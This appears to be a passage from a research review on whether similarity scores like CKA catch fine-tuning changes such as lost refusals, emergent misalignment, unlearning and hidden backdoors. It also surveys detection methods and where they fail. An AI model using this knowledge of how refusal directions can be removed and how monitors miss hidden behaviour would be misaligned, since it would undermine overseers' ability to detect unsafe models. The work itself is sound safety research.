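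Guo and colleagues infer that the models still represented harmful requests as harmful, but that this information no longer led to a refusal, which they call a routing failure. To test this, they applied the model's final output weights to the activations at each layer and compared the scores of typical refusal words with those of typical compliant words. After fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose in the later layers, but those of compliant words rose more.

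They also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the last layer's activations restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. However, only a rescaling step and the output weights follow that layer, so copying its activations would restore the original choice of first word almost regardless of where the damage had occurred. The results for other layers are more informative. The effect grew with depth and was largest at the last layer, which suggests that much of the damage occurred late in the network. If it were confined to the early layers, copying the activations that follow them should have restored most refusals.

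*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a similar pattern after fine-tuning a chat model on insecure code. The model's early-layer activations resembled those of the original chat model, but its deeper-layer activations moved towards those of the base model, the version without chat and safety training. High CKA in the early layers of such a model would be unsurprising and would give little evidence about its refusals.

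Research on weights instead of activations also suggests that safety depends on a few sensitive directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, developed a theory of why training on harmless data would affect them. Let Δθ be the change in a model's weights, and let F be the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly small weight changes affect the probabilities of the model's answers. For a small change, the loss of a behaviour such as refusal is approximately

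loss ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

Here the loss is the drop in the log-probability of the desired answers. If F has only a few large eigenvalues, most changes to the weights cause almost no loss. A random change of length η in a model with *n* weights has an expected loss of η² tr(F)/(2*n*), where tr(F) is the sum of the eigenvalues. With billions of weights, random changes would almost always be safe.

But fine-tuning does not move the weights at random. Springer and colleagues show that even if training starts at right angles to the sensitive directions, the curvature of the new task's loss can bend its path towards them. Under their assumptions, the distance moved along the sensitive directions grows at least in proportion to γ*t*², where *t* is training time and γ measures how strongly the path bends. Since the loss depends on the square of that distance, it grows at least in proportion to

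λγ²*t*⁴

where λ is the smallest curvature among the sensitive directions. Doubling the training time would then multiply the loss by 16. The result applies only to early training, and it assumes that the original model already gives the desired answers with exactly the right probabilities. It also describes a gradual decline in log-probability, which need not translate directly into a refusal rate.

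Guo and colleagues' measurements are consistent with the theory's premise that sensitivity is concentrated. When they counted the 64 largest eigenvalues of each part of the network, the largest direction accounted for 49.1% of the total for refusals and 27.1% for science questions. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the largest eigenvalue in one part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. When they chose the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, the attack success rate still rose to between 52.7% and 70.6%. Avoiding an obvious conflict at the start of training was not enough to preserve safety, as Springer and colleagues would predict.

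*LoX* (2025) found that safety training changes a model's weights mainly along a few directions, and that models that retained less of this change after learning to solve mathematics problems had lost more of their safety. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) found that switching off 0.1% of the activations in a model's feed-forward blocks more than halved refusals in most of the models tested.

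These results make it plausible that a model could lose its refusals with little change in CKA, but sensitive directions in the weights need not correspond to low-variance directions in the activations. *Q-realign* (2026) found changes that CKA would be more likely to detect. Fine-tuning blurred the separation between harmful and harmless requests in the intermediate layers, and answers decoded from those layers contained far fewer refusals. If the separation accounts for much of the variance on a balanced set of prompts, losing it should lower CKA. The finding also conflicts with the view that fine-tuning leaves recognition of harmful requests intact and only disrupts the final decision. The results may differ because of the training data, since *Q-realign* varied the share of harmful examples, whereas Zhu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues used harmless data.

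Low-rank fine-tuning is probably a better place to look for a safety change that CKA misses than full fine-tuning on 100 examples. After low-rank training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, Guo and colleagues' Llama model with the lighter safety training had an attack success rate of 58.8%, up from 0%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 66.5% to 64.5%. Guo and colleagues did not calculate CKA for this model. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples involved few updates, but it lowered the Llama models' MMLU accuracy by about 14 percentage points, so CKA may well have fallen too.

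## New skills and suppressed knowledge under high similarity

Besides studying refusal, researchers have compared activations before and after training that teaches a model a task, and before and after unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge. The unlearning results support a partial defence of high similarity scores, because a model can keep information that it no longer uses in its answers.

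### Learning a task

Kowsher and colleagues measured accuracy, predictions and layerwise CKA in the same fine-tuned models. Their method, SliceFine, adds no new weights. It trains a slice of a few neighbouring rows or columns in each weight matrix and switches to another slice at intervals. Changing one column can move a layer's output along only one direction, by an amount proportional to the value of a single input unit.

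They first trained RoBERTa-base, a text Transformer, for 100 steps on MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs, some of which are paraphrases. They then used SliceFine to train the resulting model on six tasks, with slices of width 1, 3, 5 or 7. They measured the change in the model's predictions using KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical.

On MRPC and on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the narrowest slices already gave high accuracy. KL divergence was small, and CKA stayed high even in the last layer. On SST-2 and on CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, wider slices improved accuracy, changed the predictions more, and lowered CKA in the upper layers.

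CKA and the predictions agree here, but the comparison makes high CKA scores more likely on the paraphrase tasks, because the model had already learned something about paraphrases before the first measurement and had less left to learn. The results therefore don't show that a model can gain a large new skill with little change in CKA.

On the paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP, a few principal directions accounted for more than 85% of the variance, while on SST-2 and CoLA it was spread over more directions. Kowsher and colleagues argue that narrow slices work well when variance is concentrated. But concentration also makes CKA less sensitive to changes in the weaker directions. Suppose one direction holds 90% of a layer's variance and ten others hold 1% each. Deleting the ten weak directions gives a CKA of 0.9994. If the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions, deleting ten of them removes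 the same 10% of the variance but gives a CKA of 0.949. Some of the difference between the tasks may therefore come from CKA itself.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give a clearer example of a model learning a new skill while its similarity score stays high. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. In supervised training, the model learned from correct answers written in advance. In reinforcement learning, it generated its own answers and received a reward for correct ones. Both methods could reach high accuracy on the new task, but supervised training reduced the model's performance on six unrelated benchmarks much more.

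They then took models that had reached similar accuracy on the new task and compared each with the original on random Wikipedia paragraphs. Similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training. These scores use CKNNA, a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models, so they can't be compared directly with linear CKA scores.

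The score reflected how well the models had kept their older abilities but not how much they had learned, since they had learned the new task about equally well. A developer who took 0.94 to mean that training had changed little would have been roughly right about the benchmarks and wrong about the new task. The Wikipedia paragraphs were unrelated to that task, so the score could have missed larger changes on the task's own inputs.

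Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference between the methods in terms of output probabilities. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly with probability P, spread over many possible wordings. Among all distributions that contain only correct answers, the closest one to the original keeps the relative probabilities of those wordings. Its KL divergence from the original is

−log P

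or 0.69 if P is 0.5. Supervised training may instead push the model towards one particular wording. If the original model gave that wording a probability of 0.01, the divergence is −log 0.01, or 4.6. Reinforcement learning tends towards the closer solution because it strengthens answers that the model already produces. Shenfeld and colleagues prove this under idealised conditions that neural networks do not fully satisfy. The proof says nothing about activations, so it makes the gap between 0.94 and 0.56 plausible without predicting it.

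### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on a narrow topic can also change behaviour far outside it. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on data such as risky financial advice starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined whether internal changes track this behaviour as it appears and disappears. They trained low-rank adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases that alternated between risky and safe financial advice. At regular intervals, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had a judge model identify the ones that were coherent but misaligned.

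They measured drift in the adapter weights, not in activations. If v(t) is a list of these weights at step *t*, their measure is the cosine of the angle between two displacements:

cos(v(t − 5) − v(t), v(t + 5) − v(t))

The measure of how sharply the weights turn during training is −1 when they move in a straight line and +1 when they turn back on themselves. Earlier research had reported a sharp turn around the onset of misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw a spike near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not match the misalignment rates. In later phases the measure oscillated more strongly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

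This is evidence against one proposed internal sign of misalignment, but it has little direct bearing on CKA. The proposed sign measures how sharply the weights change direction, so a model could drift steadily towards misalignment without affecting it. Rao and colleagues also appear to have compared the spike in a rank-1 adapter run with misalignment rates from rank-32 adapter runs.

Rao and colleagues' behavioural results were also sensitive to the training data. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and further training on risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the realigned model again. Such an artefact could distort any comparison between behaviour and internal change, whichever similarity index a researcher uses.

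The rank-1 adapter is interesting for another reason, because it was enough to cause broad misalignment. For a layer with input **x**, a rank-1 adapter adds

(**a** · **x**) **b**

to the output, where **a** and **b** are learned vectors. It moves every prompt along the same direction **b**, and only the distance varies. If that distance is nearly the same for all prompts, the adapter behaves much like a single constant vector added to the activations.

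A centred index would register only the variation in that distance. Let the factor **a** · **x** have mean *m* and standard deviation σ over the comparison inputs. Centring removes the shared shift *m***b**. What remains, relative to the strongest principal direction, is

|E|/s = σ‖**b**‖ / √v₁

where v₁ is that direction's variance. For example, let **b** have length 1 and v₁ be 100, and suppose the adapter moves prompts by 20 units on average with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average shift is twice the standard deviation of the strongest direction. Yet |E|/s is only 0.05, so the earlier bound guarantees a CKA of at least 0.9947. A readout with fixed weights **w** would receive a shift of about 20 **w** · **b** on every prompt.

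This applies to the layer where the shift occurs. Later layers are nonlinear and may turn a constant shift into different changes for different prompts, which would lower their CKA scores. One large constant vector therefore explains a high score at a single layer more easily than high scores throughout the network.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested how widely such shifts are shared. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on several narrow datasets and measured each prompt's shift by subtracting its activations before training from those afterwards. They then reconstructed each evaluation prompt's shift from the average shift of the training prompts plus a limited number of principal directions of the training shifts. The evaluation prompts shifted in similar directions to the training prompts, although they concerned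 other subjects. A good reconstruction could mean that every prompt shifted by the same vector, or that the shifts varied within the same few directions.

The behavioural effect varied by question, with harmlessness scores ranging from 73 to 99 out of 100 in one set of results. Activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores afterwards. A constant shift could produce this pattern, because prompts that start closer to a decision boundary would cross it first. Zhang and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the more an evaluation prompt's representation resembles those of the training prompts, the more its shift resembles theirs. They found a positive correlation between these two similarities at the last prompt token. If they are right, the shift varies between prompts, and a centred index would register at least some of it.

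### Knowledge that disappears from the outputs

Unlearning provides the strongest examples of behaviour changing greatly while similarity stays high. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter language model, with gradient ascent, which adjusts a model's weights to make it worse at predicting chosen text. They did this for 100 successive requests to forget arXiv abstracts and GitHub code, then briefly retrained the model on the forgotten text. The table shows its accuracy on that text and on text it was supposed to retain.

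| Learning rate | Forgotten text: before, after unlearning, after retraining | Retained text: before, after unlearning, after retraining | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 78.9%, 16.8%, 80.8% | 65.5%, 14.4%, 65.2% | about 1 |
| 0.000005 | 78.9%, 9.1%, 80.0% | 65.5%, 6.2%, 65.0% | about 1 |
| 0.00003 | 78.9%, 0.0%, 2.1% | 65.5%, 0.0%, 1.8% | low |

At the middle learning rate, the model lost much more than the chosen text. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 39.6% to zero. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, it fell from 73.1% to 19.6%, which is no better than guessing. Retraining brought the scores back to 39.9% and 70.2%. A model can therefore fail both tests while its CKA with a working version is close to 1.

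Xu and colleagues plot the CKA scores by layer and summarise them as about 1. They describe the similarity as recovering after retraining, so it may have dipped slightly beforehand. Prompts from the retained text gave similar results. When they made only one unlearning request, CKA was nearly 1 at every layer before and after retraining, and the damage to retained text was much smaller.

Their explanation is that small weight changes, particularly in the last layers, can greatly alter the output probabilities while leaving most of the internal structure intact. Another of their measures suggests that a shared shift in the activations also contributed. They projected the average activation at each layer onto the original model's two strongest principal directions and measured how far it had moved. Averaged over layers and four training runs, this distance was 11.5 after unlearning at the middle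 learning rate and 1.4 after retraining. At the highest rate, it was 133 after unlearning and 105 after retraining.

Centring removes shifts in the average activation. At the middle rate, the average activation moved away and then came most of the way back, while CKA stayed near 1. The size of 11.5 is hard to judge without knowing how widely the activations were spread.

A model retrained on the forgotten text could simply learn it again, so a recovery in accuracy does not prove that the knowledge had survived. Xu and colleagues therefore also retrained the model on other data. Unlearning with a learning rate of 0.000006 had reduced its accuracy on the forgotten text from 78.9% to zero. The next table shows how much accuracy returned for each source and amount of retraining data, where 100% means as much data as the forgotten text contained.

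| Amount of retraining data | Forgotten text | Retained text | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Training on text unrelated to the forgotten material restored accuracy to 65.7%, so most of what the model needed must still have been present in its weights. But unlearning had destroyed the model's general ability to predict text, and any ordinary text could help restore that, so the recovered accuracy may not reflect specific knowledge of the forgotten abstracts and code. A model that had never seen this material would also predict some of it correctly, and comparing the two would show how much of the 65.7% came from specific knowledge.

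Recovering the lost knowledge required fine-tuning the model. Paraphrasing the prompts, adding a known jailbreak, giving five examples from the forgotten text and storing the weights at lower precision all left accuracy at 0.03% or below. Someone who could only send prompts to this model could not have recovered the knowledge, but someone who could fine-tune it would have regained most of the lost accuracy with a tenth of the original text.

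Three other language models followed the same pattern. Llama-3-8B, for example, fell from 76.4% to 0.4% on the forgotten text after mild unlearning and returned to 76.5% after retraining. After harsher unlearning, it stayed at 0.02%.

### Comparing with a model that never learned

Image classifiers allow a better test, because it is practical to train one from scratch without the data to be forgotten. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) used several existing unlearning methods to remove 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from a trained classifier. They then used CKA to compare the resulting features with those of the original model and of a model retrained without the 100 classes. After every method, the features were more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's, although some methods, including gradient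 ascent, produced features very dissimilar to both.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the methods do not remove enough information from the features. But almost any light edit would leave a model closer to the original than to one trained from new random weights. The similarity between two retrained models is the more useful reference.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) provide that reference in *Erased, but Not Gone*. They trained ten image classifiers from scratch on nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, then compared them with an eleventh retrained model, the original model and the results of several unlearning methods. The table includes four of these methods. POUR-P, by Le and colleagues, removes one direction from the features without retraining the encoder.

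| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Accuracy on other classes | CKA with retrained models, forgotten class | CKA with retrained models, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 98.7% | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 99.0% | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| SSD | 0.0% | 97.4% | 0.603 | 0.897 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0% | 97.9% | 0.087 | 0.786 |
| POUR-P | 0.0% | 98.4% | 0.627 | 0.915 |

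In these results, CKA similarity to retrained models does not determine accuracy on the forgotten class. All four methods reduced that accuracy to zero with little effect on the other classes, yet their CKA scores on the forgotten class range from 0.087 to 0.627. The original model, which still recognised the class almost perfectly, scores 0.580, within that range.

CKA does not directly measure remaining knowledge. Amnesiac scored 0.087, so its representation of the forgotten class is very unlike a retrained model's. This could be because information remains or because the method scrambled the representation. To distinguish these possibilities, Yong and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on a small part of the forgotten class and counted how many passes over the data each needed to reach 90% accuracy. They report that mismatches with the retrained models were associated with faster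 recovery. This is better evidence of surviving information than the CKA scores alone.

### Represented but not used

These results help defend similarity indices against their critics. An index compares internal representations, so it should stay high when they survive, even if the model stops using them. When Xu and colleagues' model lost its abilities at a CKA of about 1, the damage was easy to repair, as the high score would lead one to expect. Judged by accuracy tests alone, the damage would have looked permanent. At the highest learning rate, CKA was low and retraining failed.

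The same reasoning may apply to refusals. Guo and colleagues fully restored them with ten safety examples, which suggests that their fine-tuned models had kept much of what refusal requires. If a high similarity score indicated that a lost behaviour was easy to restore, a developer could use the score to choose a repair, though the behaviour would be missing until the repair was made. For dangerous knowledge, a high score would mean that someone with access to the weights might recover the knowledge.

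However, CKA cannot fully support this reply. Xu and colleagues interpret values near 1 as nearly identical subspaces, but CKA also stays near 1 when many faint directions are deleted. In Pont and Garth's experiments on online comments, erasing a concept removed most of the linear information about it, yet CKA was still about 0.99. A high score therefore makes it likely that the strongest patterns survived, but it does not show that any particular piece of knowledge did. In the unlearning studies, the evidence of what the models could recover came from retraining them, not from CKA.

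The link between CKA and recovery also comes from comparing mild with severe damage. Xu and colleagues' highest learning rate was six times the middle one, and nearly any measure of damage would distinguish the resulting models. A harder test would compare models that have similar CKA scores but differ in whether they have permanently lost specific knowledge. Xu and colleagues came closest to producing such a loss with a method that updates only the most influential weights. In one run, accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on retained text fell from 65.5% to 51.4%, so the damage extended beyond the target. They also did not retrain this model on the forgotten text, although doing so had restored other models fastest.

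### Whether similarity falls where it matters

Li and colleagues found that the layers most important to a task were generally not those that had changed most. This is evidence against assuming that the layers with the lowest similarity scores are those where behaviour changed.

Kim and colleagues found a related problem in unlearning. They repeated each method while training only the classifier's final layer, which leaves the features that feed into it unchanged, and compared the results with models in which every layer could change. The features were very similar in both cases, and the models' accuracy scores were close. Much of the forgetting in the outputs therefore needed only a change in the final layer, which a CKA score for the features does not measure.

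The overall amount of internal change can also be a poor guide to behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues tested which measures predict how much a model forgets, using a network small enough to train hundreds of times. They first trained it on small sets of images to distinguish odd from even digits and to recognise clothing. They then fine-tuned it on the digit task alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing task. For each measure, they fitted a curve to all the runs and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explained.

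| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original to the fine-tuned model | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the opposite direction | 0.93 |
| Distance between activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Distance between weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

The change in predictions on the digit task, measured by KL divergence, predicted the loss of the other skill better than the change in activations did. The same amount of change in activations went with different amounts of forgetting under supervised training and reinforcement learning. The activation changes were measured with plain distances, not CKA, and the network had only three layers. In the language models, KL divergence explained less of the variation in forgetting than in this small network, with an R² of 0.71.

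Xu and colleagues' measure of how far the average activation moves has a similar weakness. Within a single unlearning method, larger distances generally went with poorer recovery, but between methods, the model that had moved less could recover less. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent at a low learning rate moved the average by 2.56 and reduced accuracy on the forgotten text to zero, but retraining raised it to 77.2%. Negative preference optimisation, which penalises the model for producing the text to be forgotten, moved the average by only 1.26 at a high learning rate, yet accuracy was 20.6% after unlearning and rose only to 43.6% after retraining.

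Similarity scores are more useful for locating the layers that matter when they contrast two kinds of input and an experiment then tests the layers they suggest. In Zhu and colleagues' penalty experiment, for example, protecting the layers with the largest contrast in CKA was enough in the 7B model but not in the 3B model, so even this contrast did not identify every layer that mattered.

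## Measures that pick up what whole-layer scores miss

Displacement along a safety direction, linear probes and the ratio of CKA scores on harmful and harmless prompts can each reveal a change that a single CKA score hides, but using them requires deciding in advance which behaviour to look for. Other measures require less prior knowledge. Some split activations into many small features, some subtract one model's activations from the other's, and some connect the first half of one model to the second half of the other. A measure that detects faint changes is only useful if it doesn't also detect the many changes that don't affect behaviour.

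### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Python programming. For activations **h**, the autoencoder first calculates a strength for every feature,

**a** = W(**h** − **b**) + **c**

where W, **b** and **c** are learned. It then sets each strength to zero unless it exceeds that feature's threshold.

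Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used autoencoders that Google had trained on Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model. Chopra fully fine-tuned four copies of the model, each on a different task, and compared each copy with the original on test prompts from its task. The raw score is the cosine similarity between a token's activations before and after fine-tuning, averaged over tokens and prompts. The feature score is the same calculation on the unchanged autoencoder's output. The table shows both scores at layer 22 of 26.

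| Fine-tuning task | Training examples | Raw cosine | Feature cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The raw score compares each token only with itself, before and after training, and skips centring, so it differs from CKA. Any component that all tokens share therefore keeps the score high. Suppose a token's activations before and after training share a component of length 10, and the remainders each have length 2 and are orthogonal to that component and to each other. The raw cosine is 100/104, or 0.96. If subtracting **b** removes the shared component, the cosine of the remainders is zero.

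The thresholds widen the gap. If two features each have a threshold of 1 and a strength of 1.05, and fine-tuning lowers one strength to 0.95, the cosine between the strengths before and after is 0.999. But the weakened feature is now below its threshold and switches off, which reduces the cosine to 0.71. A feature score can therefore exaggerate a small change. Chopra did not measure how far a random change of the same size would lower the feature score, so we can't tell how much of the fall to 0.557 is meaningful.

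A fall in feature similarity does not show that a model's safety has changed either. The largest fall came from training on language inference, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Refusal training and training on school mathematics produced almost identical scores, and Chopra did not test whether any of the models behaved differently on harmful requests.

Chopra reports one pattern specific to safety, but it is little evidence for a distinct safety mechanism. Refusal training altered 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, whereas the other tasks altered at least as many at layer 22 as at layer 7. The procedure selects ten features for each unusual direction of change, so the refusal counts reflect only three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

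Looking at which features changed and what they do is more informative than a whole-layer score. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. The autoencoders reconstructed the chat models' activations only 7% to 9% less well than the base models'. But on tokens where the two versions differed substantially, the versions shared only 10% to 50% of their active features. Galichin and colleagues infer that chat training mostly changes when existing features become active, rather than creating new ones.

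They tested this on refusals in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. For each version, they listed the 64 features whose activity increased most on harmful instructions compared with harmless ones. Only five features appeared in both lists. They then combined the features in each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible, and removed the resulting direction while the model answered harmful requests. The share of safe answers fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's features, but only to about 70% with the base model's. Adding the direction built from the chat model's features also made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests.

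This is good evidence that the drifted features help produce refusals, but weaker evidence that comparing features could have revealed a change in refusals to someone who wasn't looking for one. Galichin and colleagues needed harmful and harmless prompts to select the features, and fitted the combination to a refusal direction they already knew. The base model also has no chat template, so its activations came from a different final token.

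An autoencoder trained on the original model may lack features for what fine-tuning adds. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained low-rank adapters for Gemma 2 9B on Alpaca and passed the resulting changes in activations through the base model's autoencoders. The reconstruction error was between 1.13 and 2.46 times the size of the change, so an output of zero would have been more accurate. Autoencoders trained on the changes reduced the error by 46% to 86%. The base autoencoders' large errors are compatible with the good reconstructions in *Feature Drift*, because full activations consist mostly of what both versions of the model share. Part of the error may also arise because the base autoencoders were not trained on differences between activations.

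### Whether a more sensitive score is better

Shesha measures how consistently a model arranges its inputs. It splits a layer's units at random into two halves, calculates the cosine distance between every pair of inputs using each half separately, and correlates the two rankings of distances. The score is the average correlation over 30 random splits.

Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, proposes Shesha for detecting drift in deployed models. But the drift results use a different calculation, which compares two models using all their units:

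drift = 1 − rank correlation between the two models' tables of distances

This measure is a form of representational similarity analysis, not a split-half score. Raju compared it with 1 − debiased CKA and 1 − Procrustes similarity on 23 pairs of models, nearly all a base model and its instruction-tuned version. In separate tests, Raju damaged models with random noise, lower numerical precision or random low-rank changes to the weights, and measured how far their accuracy at classifying film reviews fell. Raju counted a warning as a false alarm if accuracy had fallen by less than 1%.

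| Result | Shesha | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drift, 23 pairs | 25.1% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Average drift, two Llama pairs | 34.0% | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Correlation with accuracy loss, 26 sentence-embedding models | 0.927 | 0.937 | 0.935 |
| Correlation with accuracy loss, 15 language models | 0.915 | 0.912 | 0.903 |
| False alarms | 7.3% | 7.3% | 44% |

A chart in the same paper puts the false alarms at 6.5% for Shesha and 38.7% for Procrustes, but the contrast is similar.

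Raju concludes that CKA underestimates the effects of instruction tuning because it ignores rotations. That can't explain these drift figures, since rotating all of a model's activations also leaves the cosine distances between inputs unchanged. The two scores are on different scales as well, because CKA is based on a cosine between Gram matrices and the other score on a correlation between ranks. A drift of 25% on one therefore need not be twice as large a change as a drift of 13% on the other.

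Centring may account for some of the gap. Raju added each model's chat template to the prompts if it had one, and averaged the activations over all tokens. A template adds nearly the same tokens to every prompt, which shifts all the averages in a similar direction. CKA's centring removes most of this shift, but the shift can change cosine distances. Some of the drift may therefore come from the template instead of the training. One of the 23 pairs was two versions of Pythia trained on different versions of the same text, not an instruction-tuned pair.

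Raju also presents Shesha as an earlier warning than CKA. As noise increased, Shesha crossed a 5% drift threshold before CKA in 19 of 26 models and at the same noise level in the other seven. This advantage depends on using the same threshold for every score. At one noise level, where accuracy had dropped by 0.4%, average drift was 5.4% for Shesha, 3.9% for CKA and 15.4% for Procrustes. A CKA threshold of 3.9% would therefore have given a warning at about the same point as a Shesha threshold of 5.4%. A higher threshold for Procrustes would also have avoided many of its false alarms.

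The area under the ROC curve avoids this problem because it summarises detections and false alarms over all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1. On the low-rank changes, Shesha scored 0.990, Procrustes 0.988 and CKA 0.987. Greater sensitivity therefore gave little advantage here, since all three scores ranked the damaged models in nearly the same order.

These tests are also easier than detecting a loss of refusals, because random noise affects every direction at once, so any global score should rise as accuracy falls. Raju acknowledges that Shesha does not isolate damage in specific subspaces. In another experiment, Raju measured how easily adding a vector to the activations of 35 models could change their sentiment classifications. The split-half score correlated at only 0.10 with this effect. A version that compared the distances with the sentiment labels reached 0.96, and several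 standard measures also did well. A general consistency score can evidently miss a property that matters for a particular task.

### Subtracting one model's activations from the other's

Subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same input removes the variation the two models share. If fine-tuning lowers every prompt in the five-direction example by 0.6 along the refusal direction, CKA stays at 1, but the difference is −0.6 along that direction and zero along the others.

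Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, turned this into a method called the Activation Difference Lens. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. Centring removes this average shift from CKA. To interpret the shift, they converted it into a list of related words and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see how the model's answers changed. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", although the web texts were unrelated to finance.

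They tested the method on 33 models fine-tuned in other ways to have a narrow peculiarity, such as a false belief or a hidden love of cats. A language model acting as an investigator received the words and altered answers, and could question the original and fine-tuned models up to five times. It identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An investigator that could ask 50 questions but had no information from activation differences did so in 39%.

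The shift also affected the models' predictions. Minder and colleagues replaced each fine-tuned model's activations along the shift with the original model's. This made the fine-tuning data harder to predict in all three models tested, and ordinary web text easier to predict in two of them. They interpret the shift as a form of overfitting, because a model trained on a single subject can reduce its errors by always shifting its predictions toward that subject.

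The method works less well when training is more varied. Chat training left little or no readable trace. When Minder and colleagues mixed equal amounts of web text and fine-tuning data, the investigators could no longer reliably name even the broad subject. Adding a tenth as much web text as fine-tuning data was enough to remove the trace from a small Llama model, but that model also learned the false facts less well. In the other two models, adding web text weakened the trace but had much less effect on what they learned, so a weak trace doesn't guarantee that a behaviour is absent.

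Changes confined to rare inputs are even harder to detect. If fine-tuning changes only the representations of harmful prompts, the average difference on web text containing no such prompts is zero.

### False alarms and irrelevant differences

A readable difference shows that something changed, but not necessarily that the model acquired a hidden behaviour. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several methods on versions of Qwen3.5-4B with backdoors, in which a secret trigger switches on a hidden behaviour. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results had looked like successful detections, one highlighting words related to refusal and the other highlighting the trigger. Both also appeared in the controls, so they reflected what the models were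 trained on rather than the backdoor.

They scored each method by how highly it ranked a word that named the hidden behaviour. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's and translating the main directions of the difference into words put such a word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. For ordinary backdoors, comparing only the models' output probabilities worked as well as any other method. *Diff Mining* (2026) introduced that approach, which looks for words whose scores rise most often, even on text unrelated to the behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that output and activation comparisons both fail if the effects of training don't show up on ordinary text.

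Turning activation differences into full descriptions can produce false alarms. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), false mentions of a hidden word were rare for most words, but "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B models trained on other words.

Sometimes a method reports a real but irrelevant difference. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared a method based on sparse autoencoders with one that only examined the models' answers. Both methods identified harmful advice in a misaligned Qwen model, but they missed a Gemma model's hidden assumption that the user was female and reported side effects of its training instead.

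In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested most directly whether activation differences predict behaviour. They measured how far the average activation moved along seven directions, such as honesty and harmlessness, at regular points during training. Distance alone did not reliably predict behaviour. Two Llama models moved equally far along the main direction of drift, but 4.0% of one model's answers were misaligned, compared with 29.2% of the other's. Training on harmless data could also cause large shifts.

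The pattern across all seven directions was much more informative. Nghiem and colleagues used it to predict misalignment rates in 468 checkpoints from training runs on new datasets, and called a checkpoint dangerous if its measured rate exceeded 6%. The predictions missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints (about four) and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones (about five). They also outperformed predictions from sparse autoencoder features and principal directions. The method reduces the number of behavioural tests but still requires some, because the researchers first had to fit the predictor to other training runs whose misalignment rates they had measured. The predictor may also need recalibration for a different model or training method.

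### Learning one set of features for both models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models together. It represents both models' activations with one list of feature strengths **z**, but each feature has a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction is much longer in one model, the feature may be specific to that model.

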